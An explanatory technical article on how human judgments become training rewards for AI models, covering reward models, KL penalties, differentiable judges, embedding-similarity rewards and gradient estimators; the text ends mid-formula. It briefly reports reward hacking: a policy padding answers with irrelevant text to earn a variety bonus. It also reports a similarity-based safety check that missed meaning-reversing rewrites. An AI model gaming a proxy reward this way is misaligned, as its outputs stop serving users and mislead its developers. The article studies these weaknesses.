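# What Is Lost When Human Judgment Is Distilled into a Differentiable Reward

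## How does a human judgment become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it mainly where no program can check an answer, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sound. People compare some of the model's outputs and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions provide the score for the rest of the training. The finished model is therefore fitted to a prediction of human judgment, and how much of that judgment survives depends on how the prediction differs from it and how that difference affects training.

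An *oversight signal* is any information about how good an output is that developers use to train or select a model, such as a rater's choice or the result of a software test. A *surrogate* is a learned function that replaces a judgment or outcome that is too slow, too expensive or mathematically too awkward to use directly. *Distillation* here means fitting a surrogate to a record of human judgments. The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, and its answer is a sample from that distribution. A *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

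The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between short video clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a pretrained language model, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to handle almost any kind of request.

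*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps and lists separate problems under each. A judgment becomes a label, many labels become a score, and the score changes the policy. Each step can lose part of the judgment or add something that wasn't in it. The questions below cover the steps in order.

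### From judgment to label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. Answer A says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these drugs, strain the kidneys. It also asks which drug the person takes and suggests calling the pharmacist. Answer B says it's safe at the dose on the packet. A rater, usually a paid contractor, picks A. The rater may have known about the kidneys, or may just have liked the cautious tone. The record contains the question, the two answers and the choice of A, but not the reason for it.

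One reason to ask raters for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten is consistency. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience in their early trials. Another reason is that, as people have long observed, judging is easier than doing. A rater who could never have written answer A may still recognize it as the better one.

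The format of the question varies and shapes the data. The 2017 raters could call two clips equally good or decline to compare them, and the pairs they declined never entered the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and threw out ties.

Raters also work from instructions. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most tasks. They could make an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. When labeling the training data, however, the project's labelers had put helpfulness first. A conscientious rater could therefore have picked the direct, reassuring B for training and the careful A for evaluation while holding the same view of ibuprofen.

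The rater also stands in for someone else. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who employed about 40 contractors, acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

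### From labels to a score

A pile of records like "A beat B" cannot score a new answer. The usual way to get from the records to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

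If the two scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. As in chess, only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

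A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to give an output a single number, and that number plays the part of r. To build one, developers typically take a language model, remove the last layer, which would predict the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

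loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the training loss is the average over all pairs. If the reward model currently scores A one point above B and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. Had the rater chosen B, it would be 1.31. Each training step nudges the network to widen the gap in the direction the rater chose, and the nudge is strongest where the network was most wrong. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A and 27 pick B, the loss on this pair is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

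Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their labelers into five groups, training models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The models are respectable stand-ins for the labelers but far from perfect, and these accuracy figures apply to answers much like those the labelers had been ranking.

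Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. People slip even when one option is obviously better, and the plain formula gives such slips almost no probability. Many raters also record *how much* better one answer is, on a graded scale. Nathan Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that the most common practice is to discard this and keep only the winner and the loser.

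The reward model's output is a *proxy reward*, the score that training optimizes. The *true reward* is the quality the score stands for, which in the example is something like whether the answer helps the person with high blood pressure. Nobody has a formula for that, and the rater saw only two pieces of text. Developers build a reward model because it can score answers that no rater has read, to questions that no rater has seen.

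Developers can also do the same job with an *LLM judge*, an existing language model that they prompt with the question, the candidate answers and often some written criteria, and ask for a grade or a verdict. This became popular largely because human preference data is expensive. A hybrid, the *generative reward model*, also produces its verdict as text, but developers have trained it on human preferences. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on tests of reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, cites several studies for the claim that they generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce the risk of a policy exploiting the score. Both could be right, because a reward model that is less accurate on a fixed test may still hold up better when a policy trains against its score. Nvidia has kept using the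 approach for its newer models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it compares every answer with a fixed answer from a different company's model and averages the scores on separate criteria.

### From score to policy

The last step is a loop in which the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Early work usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs only the value of the score. Because the reward model is a neural network, it could also supply a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the answer would raise the score, but PPO does not use this gradient.

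Raising the score is only half of the standard objective. The other half is a penalty for straying:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started from. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of π's answers, and λ (β in many papers) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved. It is the average, over π's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If π stopped giving answers that made up half of π₀'s probability and kept the rest in proportion, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also use it to gauge how hard they have optimized.

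This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The best policy reweights the starting policy by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/λ) and dividing by Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that has zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero, however high its reward would have been.

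In a simplified version of the ibuprofen question, A and B are the only possible answers, the starting policy gives A 20% of the time, and A scores one point higher than B. The optimal policy then gives A 40% of the time with λ = 1, 65% with λ = 0.5, and over 99.9% with λ = 0.1. In every case, 27% of the raters would still pick B, so a small λ turns a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the policy. Ouyang and colleagues set λ to 0.02, at which a one-point gap would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^50 at the optimum. A real training run is finite and may end far from the optimum, so in practice the length of training matters as well as the penalty.

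Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages this kind of collapse and keeps the policy near the sort of output the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust. In their style tasks, where raters judged only the style of a text, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

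The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) have no KL penalty. They use specialist tasks such as software engineering and tool use, where rewards typically come from automatic checks or written grading criteria.

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the separate reward model by rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x). Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so the Z term cancels. The resulting loss fits the policy directly to the labels, with no scoring loop. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about what the labels mean, and the surrogate reward is still implicit in the policy.

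### Why people do not score everything

A reward model is needed because raters can't score every answer during training. Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and they estimated that this reduced the feedback required by a factor of roughly 1,000. One training run on an Atari game used 5,000 labels, which took about five hours of human work. That labor would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. A thousand times as much labeling would have cost about $36,000.

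For language models, the ratio of scored samples to human comparisons varies a lot. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks and 2 million scored samples in training, or 400 samples per comparison. For summaries they needed 60,000 comparisons, which lowers the ratio to about 33. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, so they must have read between 130,000 and 300,000 answers, while a single reinforcement learning run scored 256,000. The simple argument that people can't score enough samples by hand therefore nearly fails for a single run.

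The same reward model was used in six training runs, covering three policy sizes with two variants each. These runs required about 1.5 million scores, not counting failed or exploratory attempts. The reward model also helped choose which saved versions of other models to keep. Labelers could not have scored the answers in advance, because InstructGPT's policy produced them during training in batches of 512 and changed slightly after each batch. If labelers had done the scoring, each run would have had to stop about 500 times to wait for them.

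Current methods use still more judgments per prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training in which a generative reward model compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so sixteen answers would require 120 comparisons. Human labels, meanwhile, have stayed expensive. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert estimates that a typical multi-batch contract for human data costs around $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

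## Which oversight signals have a gradient, and which do not?

PPO does not use the reward model's gradient, but some other methods do. Whether a method can use the gradient depends on the kind of output and on what scores it.

### What a gradient requires

A score is *differentiable* with respect to an output if the output consists of numbers that can vary smoothly, and a tiny change in any of them changes the score in proportion. The gradient lists those proportions, one slope per number. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so the gradient of its score has that many slopes. One of them might show that a little more red in the top left corner would lower the score slightly.

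Training changes the policy's weights and affects the output only through them. With θ for the weights, y for the output and r for the score, the chain rule gives

dr/dθ = (dr/dy) · (dy/dθ)

Here dy/dθ is how the output changes with the weights, and dr/dy is how the score changes with the output. Backpropagation computes both derivatives by working backwards from the score. If either derivative is missing, no gradient reaches the policy.

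For text, dy/dθ fails at sampling. A language model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. The probabilities change smoothly with the weights, but the drawn token can only stay the same or switch to another, since there are no tokens in between. Suppose that, partway through an answer about ibuprofen, the model gives "safe" a probability of 62% and "unsafe" 38%. If a training step lowers "safe" to 61.9%, the same random number will still produce the same word 999 times out of 1,000, and in the remaining case the word will switch from "safe" to "unsafe".

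The evaluator can also break the chain of derivatives at dr/dy. Its score may change in jumps, or its owner may keep the weights private, so outsiders get the score but not its gradient.

Images and video avoid the sampling problem. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, and the resulting pixels change smoothly with the model's weights. Whether a gradient exists then depends only on the evaluator.

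| Oversight signal | Gradient? | Conditions | What the signal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Yes | Access to the weights; for text, also matching vocabularies and a smooth replacement for sampled tokens | How well raters like the original ones would probably like the output |
| LLM judge | Sometimes | Access to the weights, and a score taken from token probabilities; none through sampled reasoning or a closed interface | How well the output meets the written criteria, as the judge model applies them |
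| Embedding similarity | Yes | As for a reward model | Closeness to a reference, mostly in topic and wording |
| Human rater | No | Gives values only | One person's opinion of the output |
| Real-world outcome | No | Gives values only, often late | What happened after somebody used the output |
| Tool execution | No | Slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps | Whether a program ran, or a test passed |

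### Reward models and the gap between tokens

A reward model for text first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector it looks up in a table. The rest of the computation is smooth, so anyone who has the weights can compute how the score would respond to a small change in any of the vectors.

The policy still has to connect to those vectors without a random draw. One way is to feed the reward model a blend of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

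e_soft = Σ q(k) · E(k)

where q(k) is the probability of token k and E(k) is its vector in the reward model's table. In the ibuprofen example, the blend is 62% of the vector for "safe" and 38% of the vector for "unsafe". The probabilities vary smoothly, so the blend does too.

The formula only works if token k is the same token in both models' vocabularies. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026), which trained a language model through a related relaxation called Gumbel-softmax, made sure that the reward model used the generator's vocabulary. A deeper problem is that developers train reward models on real tokens, so the score for a blend of the "safe" and "unsafe" vectors may mean little.

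*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in diffusion language models, which begin with a fully masked text and fill in a few tokens at a time, in any order. At each step, the method nudges the probabilities at the masked positions toward a higher reward before the model chooses tokens.

Earlier methods fed the reward model either the blend, which gives an accurate slope at an unreliable point, or a sampled token. With a sampled token, they used a trick called straight-through estimation. The reward model scores the real token, and the algorithm then applies the resulting slope as if the blend had been the input. The score is trustworthy, but the slope belongs to a different point from the one it is moving. Tejaswi and colleagues mix the two inputs at each position:

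e = (1 − w) · e_soft + w · e_hard, with w = H(q) / log K

Here e_hard is the vector of the sampled token and K is the size of the vocabulary. H(q) is the entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the token and log K, its maximum, when every token is equally likely. The model therefore sends mostly the blend when it is confident and mostly the sampled token when it is uncertain. The gradient flows back through the blend in either case.

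In their models log K is about 11. An even spread over 150 tokens has an entropy of about 5, so w is 0.46. The 62–38 split between "safe" and "unsafe" has an entropy of 0.66, so w is 0.06 and the reward model receives almost the pure blend. The rationale is that a low-entropy blend lies close to a real token. That is true when one token dominates, but a near-even split between two distant tokens also has low entropy, and its blend is close to neither.

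The measured benefit of the mixing is modest, and most of the improvement over unguided answers came from having a gradient at all. On one set of prompts, with little randomness in sampling, choosing the best of four unguided answers gave an average reward of 0.18. Guidance with the blend alone raised this to 2.19, straight-through estimation to 2.95, and the mixture to 3.07. A separate judge model, which played no part in the guidance, ranked the four methods in the same order, with scores of 3.74, 4.12, 4.19 and 4.22. With more randomness, the blend alone earned a slightly higher reward than the mixture, 3.95 against 3.91.

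The experiments also show that vocabularies need not match completely. One of the language models shared only 45% of its tokens with one reward model and 55% with another. Tejaswi and colleagues gave the missing tokens a vector of zeros, so only shared tokens received a gradient. Guidance still beat choosing the best of four.

Training models on their own guided answers produced rewards up to 70% higher than a standard reinforcement learning method that uses only scores, given the same number of training steps. It was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. With more than four gradient updates per step, the separate judge's scores collapsed, even though the reward kept rising up to five updates on one set of prompts.

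### LLM judges that answer yes or no

An LLM judge can provide a gradient even though it replies in words. Before it produces a word, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits depend smoothly on its input. In *VL-GenRM* (2025), which covers judges of answers about images, a prompt asks whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". *SoliReward* (2025) lists this approach for video alongside the conventional one, which puts a small network on top of the model's last token, and treats the choice between them as open.

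The difference between the logits is often the more convenient form:

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the difference between their logits determines the probability of "Yes", just as a difference in reward determines the probability of a preference under Bradley-Terry. The logit difference and the probability rank outputs identically, but the logit difference has no upper limit, while the probability flattens as it approaches 1. At P(Yes) = 99%, the probability's slope with respect to the logit difference is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, so a policy trained on the probability gets little gradient to raise it further.

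The gradient disappears if the judge reasons before it answers. The judge samples its reasoning token by token, which breaks the gradient just as sampling the policy's text does. One can hold the reasoning fixed and differentiate the probability of the final "Yes", but that gradient leaves out how a different output would have changed the reasoning. The gradient is also unavailable if the judge runs behind a commercial interface, even one that reports token probabilities, because backpropagation needs the weights. *RewardDance* (2025) trained its image judge to answer yes or no and then give its reasons. For efficiency, it used only the short answer to optimize the image generator, maximizing the probability of "yes".

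*Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) describes an early use of an off-the-shelf judge in this way. Image generators often draw a pen in a cup of water as straight, though refraction should make it look bent. The method asks a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) a yes-or-no question about the image, then backpropagates from the desired answer into a small set of weights added to the generator. On a benchmark of such everyday knowledge, the share of correct images rose from 24% to 45%, with at most three minutes of training on one GPU.

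### Diffusion-DRF, step by step

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026), released in January 2026, extends the idea to video and to longer answers. Its judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay frozen throughout. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model breaks the caption of a real video into objects, actions and relations, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Some concern the match with the caption, others physical plausibility or visual quality. The final dataset has 5,077 captioned videos and 24,252 questions.
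2. The judge writes a reference answer to each question in advance, with a yes or no and a short explanation. The developers keep only the videos for which every answer is "Yes".
3. The generator makes its own video from the caption in 25 denoising steps, and a decoder turns the result into frames.
4. The judge receives ten of the 49 frames and one of the questions. For physics and visual quality it also gets ten frames of the real video for comparison. It then computes how probable each token of the stored answer is, given the new video. The loss is the average of −log p over those tokens.
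5. The gradient runs back through the judge to the pixels, through the decoder, and through the last few denoising steps. It stops there to save memory. Only the generator's weights change.

The simplest version replaces all the questions with one, "Does this video match the prompt?", and uses log P(Yes) as the reward.

Storing the explanations makes them differentiable. During training, the judge measures how well the new video fits a stored explanation of why a good one succeeds, without sampling a critique of the new video. This measurement is narrower than a considered verdict, but the content of the explanations still matters. On VBench-2.0, a suite of automatic tests for generated video, the original generator scored 52.99. Training on yes-or-no answers alone raised the score to 53.30, and adding the explanations raised it to 55.38. When the developers shuffled the explanations among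 the questions, the score fell to 52.47.

A gradient can also show where an output is wrong, which a single number cannot. The developers inserted blur, noise or a short freeze into videos and measured where the gradient concentrated. The defects took up about 10% of each video and received 25% of the gradient. With yes-or-no answers alone, they received about 13%.

Human annotators also saw a small improvement, preferring the trained model's video in 29% of comparisons and the original model's in 17%, and calling the rest ties. The gain disappeared when the developers removed the matching real videos or swapped them for unrelated ones. Training beyond about 3,000 steps still made the model collapse, so freezing a capable judge delays the problem without removing it.

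### Embedding similarity and its blind spots

The same kind of network that represents a token as a vector can represent a whole sentence. The usual measure of how close two such vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula is smooth, so the similarity has a gradient wherever a reward model would. It also takes little compute and needs only a reference answer.

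In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), that reference comes from a stronger model. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) offers cosine similarity as a practical alternative to an LLM judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) makes it the main reward for teaching a model a language with little training data. There the reward is zero up to a threshold τ and then rises in a straight line to 1:

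R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) for s > τ

where s is the cosine similarity. Below the threshold the slope is zero too, so even this signal has a flat region. The first two of these projects use reinforcement learning algorithms that need only the value of the similarity. Whatever the similarity misses affects training with or without a gradient.

Text embeddings often miss negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models in the comparison scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. This example is worse than average. Across pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation 77% of the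 time. For pairs rated one level less similar, it did so about half the time.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, 20% or 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers say this could matter in clinical notes, where "120/80" and "180/110" differ by a few characters but describe very different patients. Their test compares answers with questions, whereas a reward usually compares an answer with a reference, so the 54% figure does not apply exactly to rewards.

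Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested a case closer to that use in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They changed only the key fact in correct answers, for example replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. The average similarity between the correct and altered answers was 0.91.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in a working AI system that compared instructions before and after a rewrite and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One changed an instruction for participants with chest tightness from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.9608. With a threshold τ of 0.8 in the reward formula above, that rewrite would earn 80% of the maximum reward.

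Frias's results suggest that embeddings contain information about negation but that cosine similarity gives it too little weight. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of them. In ordinary test data, the reversal therefore shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, and the cosine mostly follows the wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap, the best two of nine setups ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each category.

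Work on images suggests the same. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its vector in a consistent direction, by about 31% of the vector's length, but barely changes the similarity score between text and image. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that two audio-text models placed a description at least as close to its negation as to its paraphrase.

The gradient is therefore small where meaning changes most. A policy trained to increase the similarity is pushed strongly toward matching the reference's topic and names, but only weakly toward getting "not" right.

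Better embeddings are possible. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which improved detection of unreliable answers in 120 of 126 tests. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an encoder designed to respond to facts and ignore style. Two texts that name the same things can still get similar embeddings when one of them misstates how those things relate, and the developers describe the encoder as "not a calibrated factuality score".

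A policy can also find the gaps in its reward by itself. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers to math problems and for variety. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which counted as variety. When the researchers multiplied the variety bonus by the similarity between the problem and the response, the model switched to adding random text superficially related to the problem.

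### Raters, real outcomes and tests

A human judgment has no formula to differentiate. One could estimate a slope by changing one number in an output slightly and asking the person to judge again. For a 512 by 512 color image, that would take at least 786,432 further judgments, and nearly all the changes would be too small for anyone to notice. A choice between A and B also stays the same under small changes until it flips.

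Real-world outcomes also have no gradient, and they usually arrive later. If a post attracts many readers, nobody can backpropagate from their response to its wording. *RLNVR* (2025) works around the delay by scoring a new post from old ones. It multiplies each old post's success by its similarity to the new post and uses the highest product as the score. The similarity has a gradient, but the score does not include readers' response to the new post.

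Tool execution is fast and exact, and its lack of a gradient has a different cause. Suppose a model writes a program that converts a dose by multiplying it by a constant c, and a unit test checks that an input of 10 gives 25, to within 0.01. The reward as a function of c is

R(c) = 1 if 2.499 < c < 2.501, and 0 otherwise

This reward is a step function of c. At c = 2.4 the reward is 0, and at c = 2.41 it is still 0, so the slope is zero even though the program has moved closer to being right. A value of 7 gets the same reward and the same slope. Inside the narrow band the reward is 1 and the slope is again zero, and at the band's two edges the reward jumps and has no slope. Rewarding the share of tests passed adds more steps, which separates better programs from worse ones, but the reward is still flat between steps. Even so, c is the easiest part of the program to vary, because most of a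 program is keywords and brackets, which do not vary smoothly.

Software for training agents reflects this. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a library with 26 ready-made reward functions for things like correct answers and proper tool use. Each returns a plain number per output. In the library's basic tool-running environment, a call to a tool that doesn't exist gets −1.

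The library includes an LLM judge too, but Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend it mainly for evaluation, because calling a hosted model for every training sample takes a lot of time for a small gain in signal. For training, they provide a compact text classifier instead, called the "distilled judge reward". A developer who fits such a classifier to a judge's verdicts gets a fast scorer with weights, which could supply a gradient even where the original judge could not. That gradient would come from an imitation of the judge, one step further from any person's opinion. AgentTune does not use it, because the training algorithm receives the classifier's score as a plain number, like the result of a unit test.

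## Does training need a differentiable signal at all?

Each training step follows a gradient, but the evaluator does not have to be differentiable. The gradient can come entirely from the policy's own probabilities, with the reward as a number that scales it. PPO works this way, and so does AgentTune with its distilled judge. Other methods also use the gradient of the reward. They can learn from fewer samples, but for text they introduce an error that more samples do not remove.

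### Learning from values alone

Training aims to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

The weights θ affect only the probabilities π(y). The reward of any particular answer is a fixed number, so the gradient of J is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text, but a small rearrangement turns it into an average over samples. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π with π ∇ log π:

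∇J = E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y)]

The *score-function estimator*, which many papers call REINFORCE, changes an answer's probability in proportion to its reward. Its name comes from the statistical term for ∇ log π, the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's score. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), the probabilities must vary continuously with the weights, but the reward can be discontinuous. The reward can therefore be a human rating or a test result.

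Suppose a policy chooses between two words, A and B, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy's one parameter θ is a logit, so the probability of A is p = σ(θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The expected reward is p, and its slope at θ = 0 is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The estimator approximates this slope from samples by multiplying each sample's reward by ∇ log π, which is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. A sample of A gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a sample of B gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Both words are equally likely, so the estimates average to the true slope of 0.25, although no single sample gives that value.

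The noise can be far worse. If A earned 101 and B earned 100, the choice between them would be the same, but the two estimates would be 50.5 and −50. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, typically the average reward, from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇ log π averages to zero. With a baseline of 100.5, both samples give 0.25.

Even with a baseline, the estimate gets noisier as answers get longer, because the estimator multiplies the gradient for every word by the same number, whichever words affected the reward. Take an answer of 64 words, each a coin flip like the one above, in which only the first word affects the reward. Every sample gives the correct gradient of 0.25 for the first word, but it also gives 0.25 or −0.25 at random for each of the other 63, whose true gradient is zero. The combined error is about eight times as long as the true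 gradient, and it takes 63 samples to average it down to the same length.

Language models still learn well this way. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 training iterations raised a small model's accuracy on math problems by 5.6 percentage points when the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward has no useful slope anywhere. GRPO needs some variety in the results, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong produces no update.

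### Following the reward's slope

The other kind of estimator moves the randomness out of the policy. It writes the output as y = g(θ, ε), where ε is noise whose distribution does not depend on θ. Once the noise is fixed, the output moves smoothly with the weights, and the chain rule gives the *pathwise gradient*:

∇J = E[(dr/dy) · (dy/dθ)]

Suppose a single pixel has brightness y = θ + ε, where ε is normal noise with variance 1, and the reward equals the brightness. The slopes of reward with respect to brightness and of brightness with respect to θ are both 1, so every sample gives a gradient of exactly 1. At θ = 0, the score-function estimate is ε², which also averages 1, but single samples range from nearly 0 to more than 4.

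The advantage grows with the number of pixels, since the reward's slope gives a separate direction for each one. He and Wu (2026) call the pathwise gradient the recommended default for continuous outputs in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, and *Diffusion-DRF* trains its video generator with one. But Schulman and colleagues point out that a rough reward function makes pathwise gradients noisy too.

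*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both estimators and a third, the measure-valued gradient, which reduces noise by evaluating the reward at additional outputs. In the two-word case, scoring both words gives the exact gradient, p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B)). With a vocabulary of 100,000 and an answer of several hundred words, scoring all the alternatives is infeasible.

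For discrete outputs such as words, no pathwise formula is exact for every smooth reward. The proof, by He and Wu, uses a reward shaped like a narrow bump. The reward equals 1 at one possible output, is flat there, and falls smoothly to 0 before it reaches any other. Its slope is zero at every possible output, so any estimator that multiplies those slopes by something gives zero. The true gradient is not zero, because making the output under the bump more likely raises the average reward.

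### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through trick

Methods that backpropagate a reward through text therefore use an approximation. The best known is Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for networks that make discrete choices. In the ibuprofen example, where the model gives "safe" 62% and "unsafe" 38%, it works as follows:

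1. The policy computes the logarithm of each word's probability, here −0.48 for "safe" and −0.97 for "unsafe".
2. The sampler draws a random number g = −log(−log u) for each word, with u uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to the logarithm. Suppose the draws are 0.2 and 1.0. The totals are then −0.28 and 0.03.
3. The word with the higher total wins, in this case "unsafe". With this kind of noise, each word wins exactly as often as its probability requires, so "safe" still comes up 62% of the time.
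4. Picking a winner is a jump, so the method replaces it with smooth weights, exp(total/τ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all words. The temperature τ sets how sharp the weights are. At τ = 1, "unsafe" gets 58% and "safe" 42%. At τ = 0.1, they get 96% and 4%.
5. The reward model receives the blend of the two words' vectors with these weights, and the gradient runs from its score back through the weights to the policy.

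The blend introduces a bias because training now raises the average score of blends, which readers never see, instead of the average score of words. A lower temperature brings the blends closer to real words but makes the gradient erratic. At τ = 0.1, the slope of the weights is 2.5 when the two totals tie and less than 0.001 when they differ by 1. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

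Gumbel-softmax performed well. In one test, a network used 20 ten-way choices to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. Its loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, compared with 73.1 with the score-function estimator. But the layers that received the blended choices were also being trained, so they learned to handle them. A reward model can't adapt this way because its weights stay frozen while the policy trains.

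The straight-through trick scores a real word but takes the gradient through the blend. It gives the reward model

y = y_hard + (y_soft − stop(y_soft))

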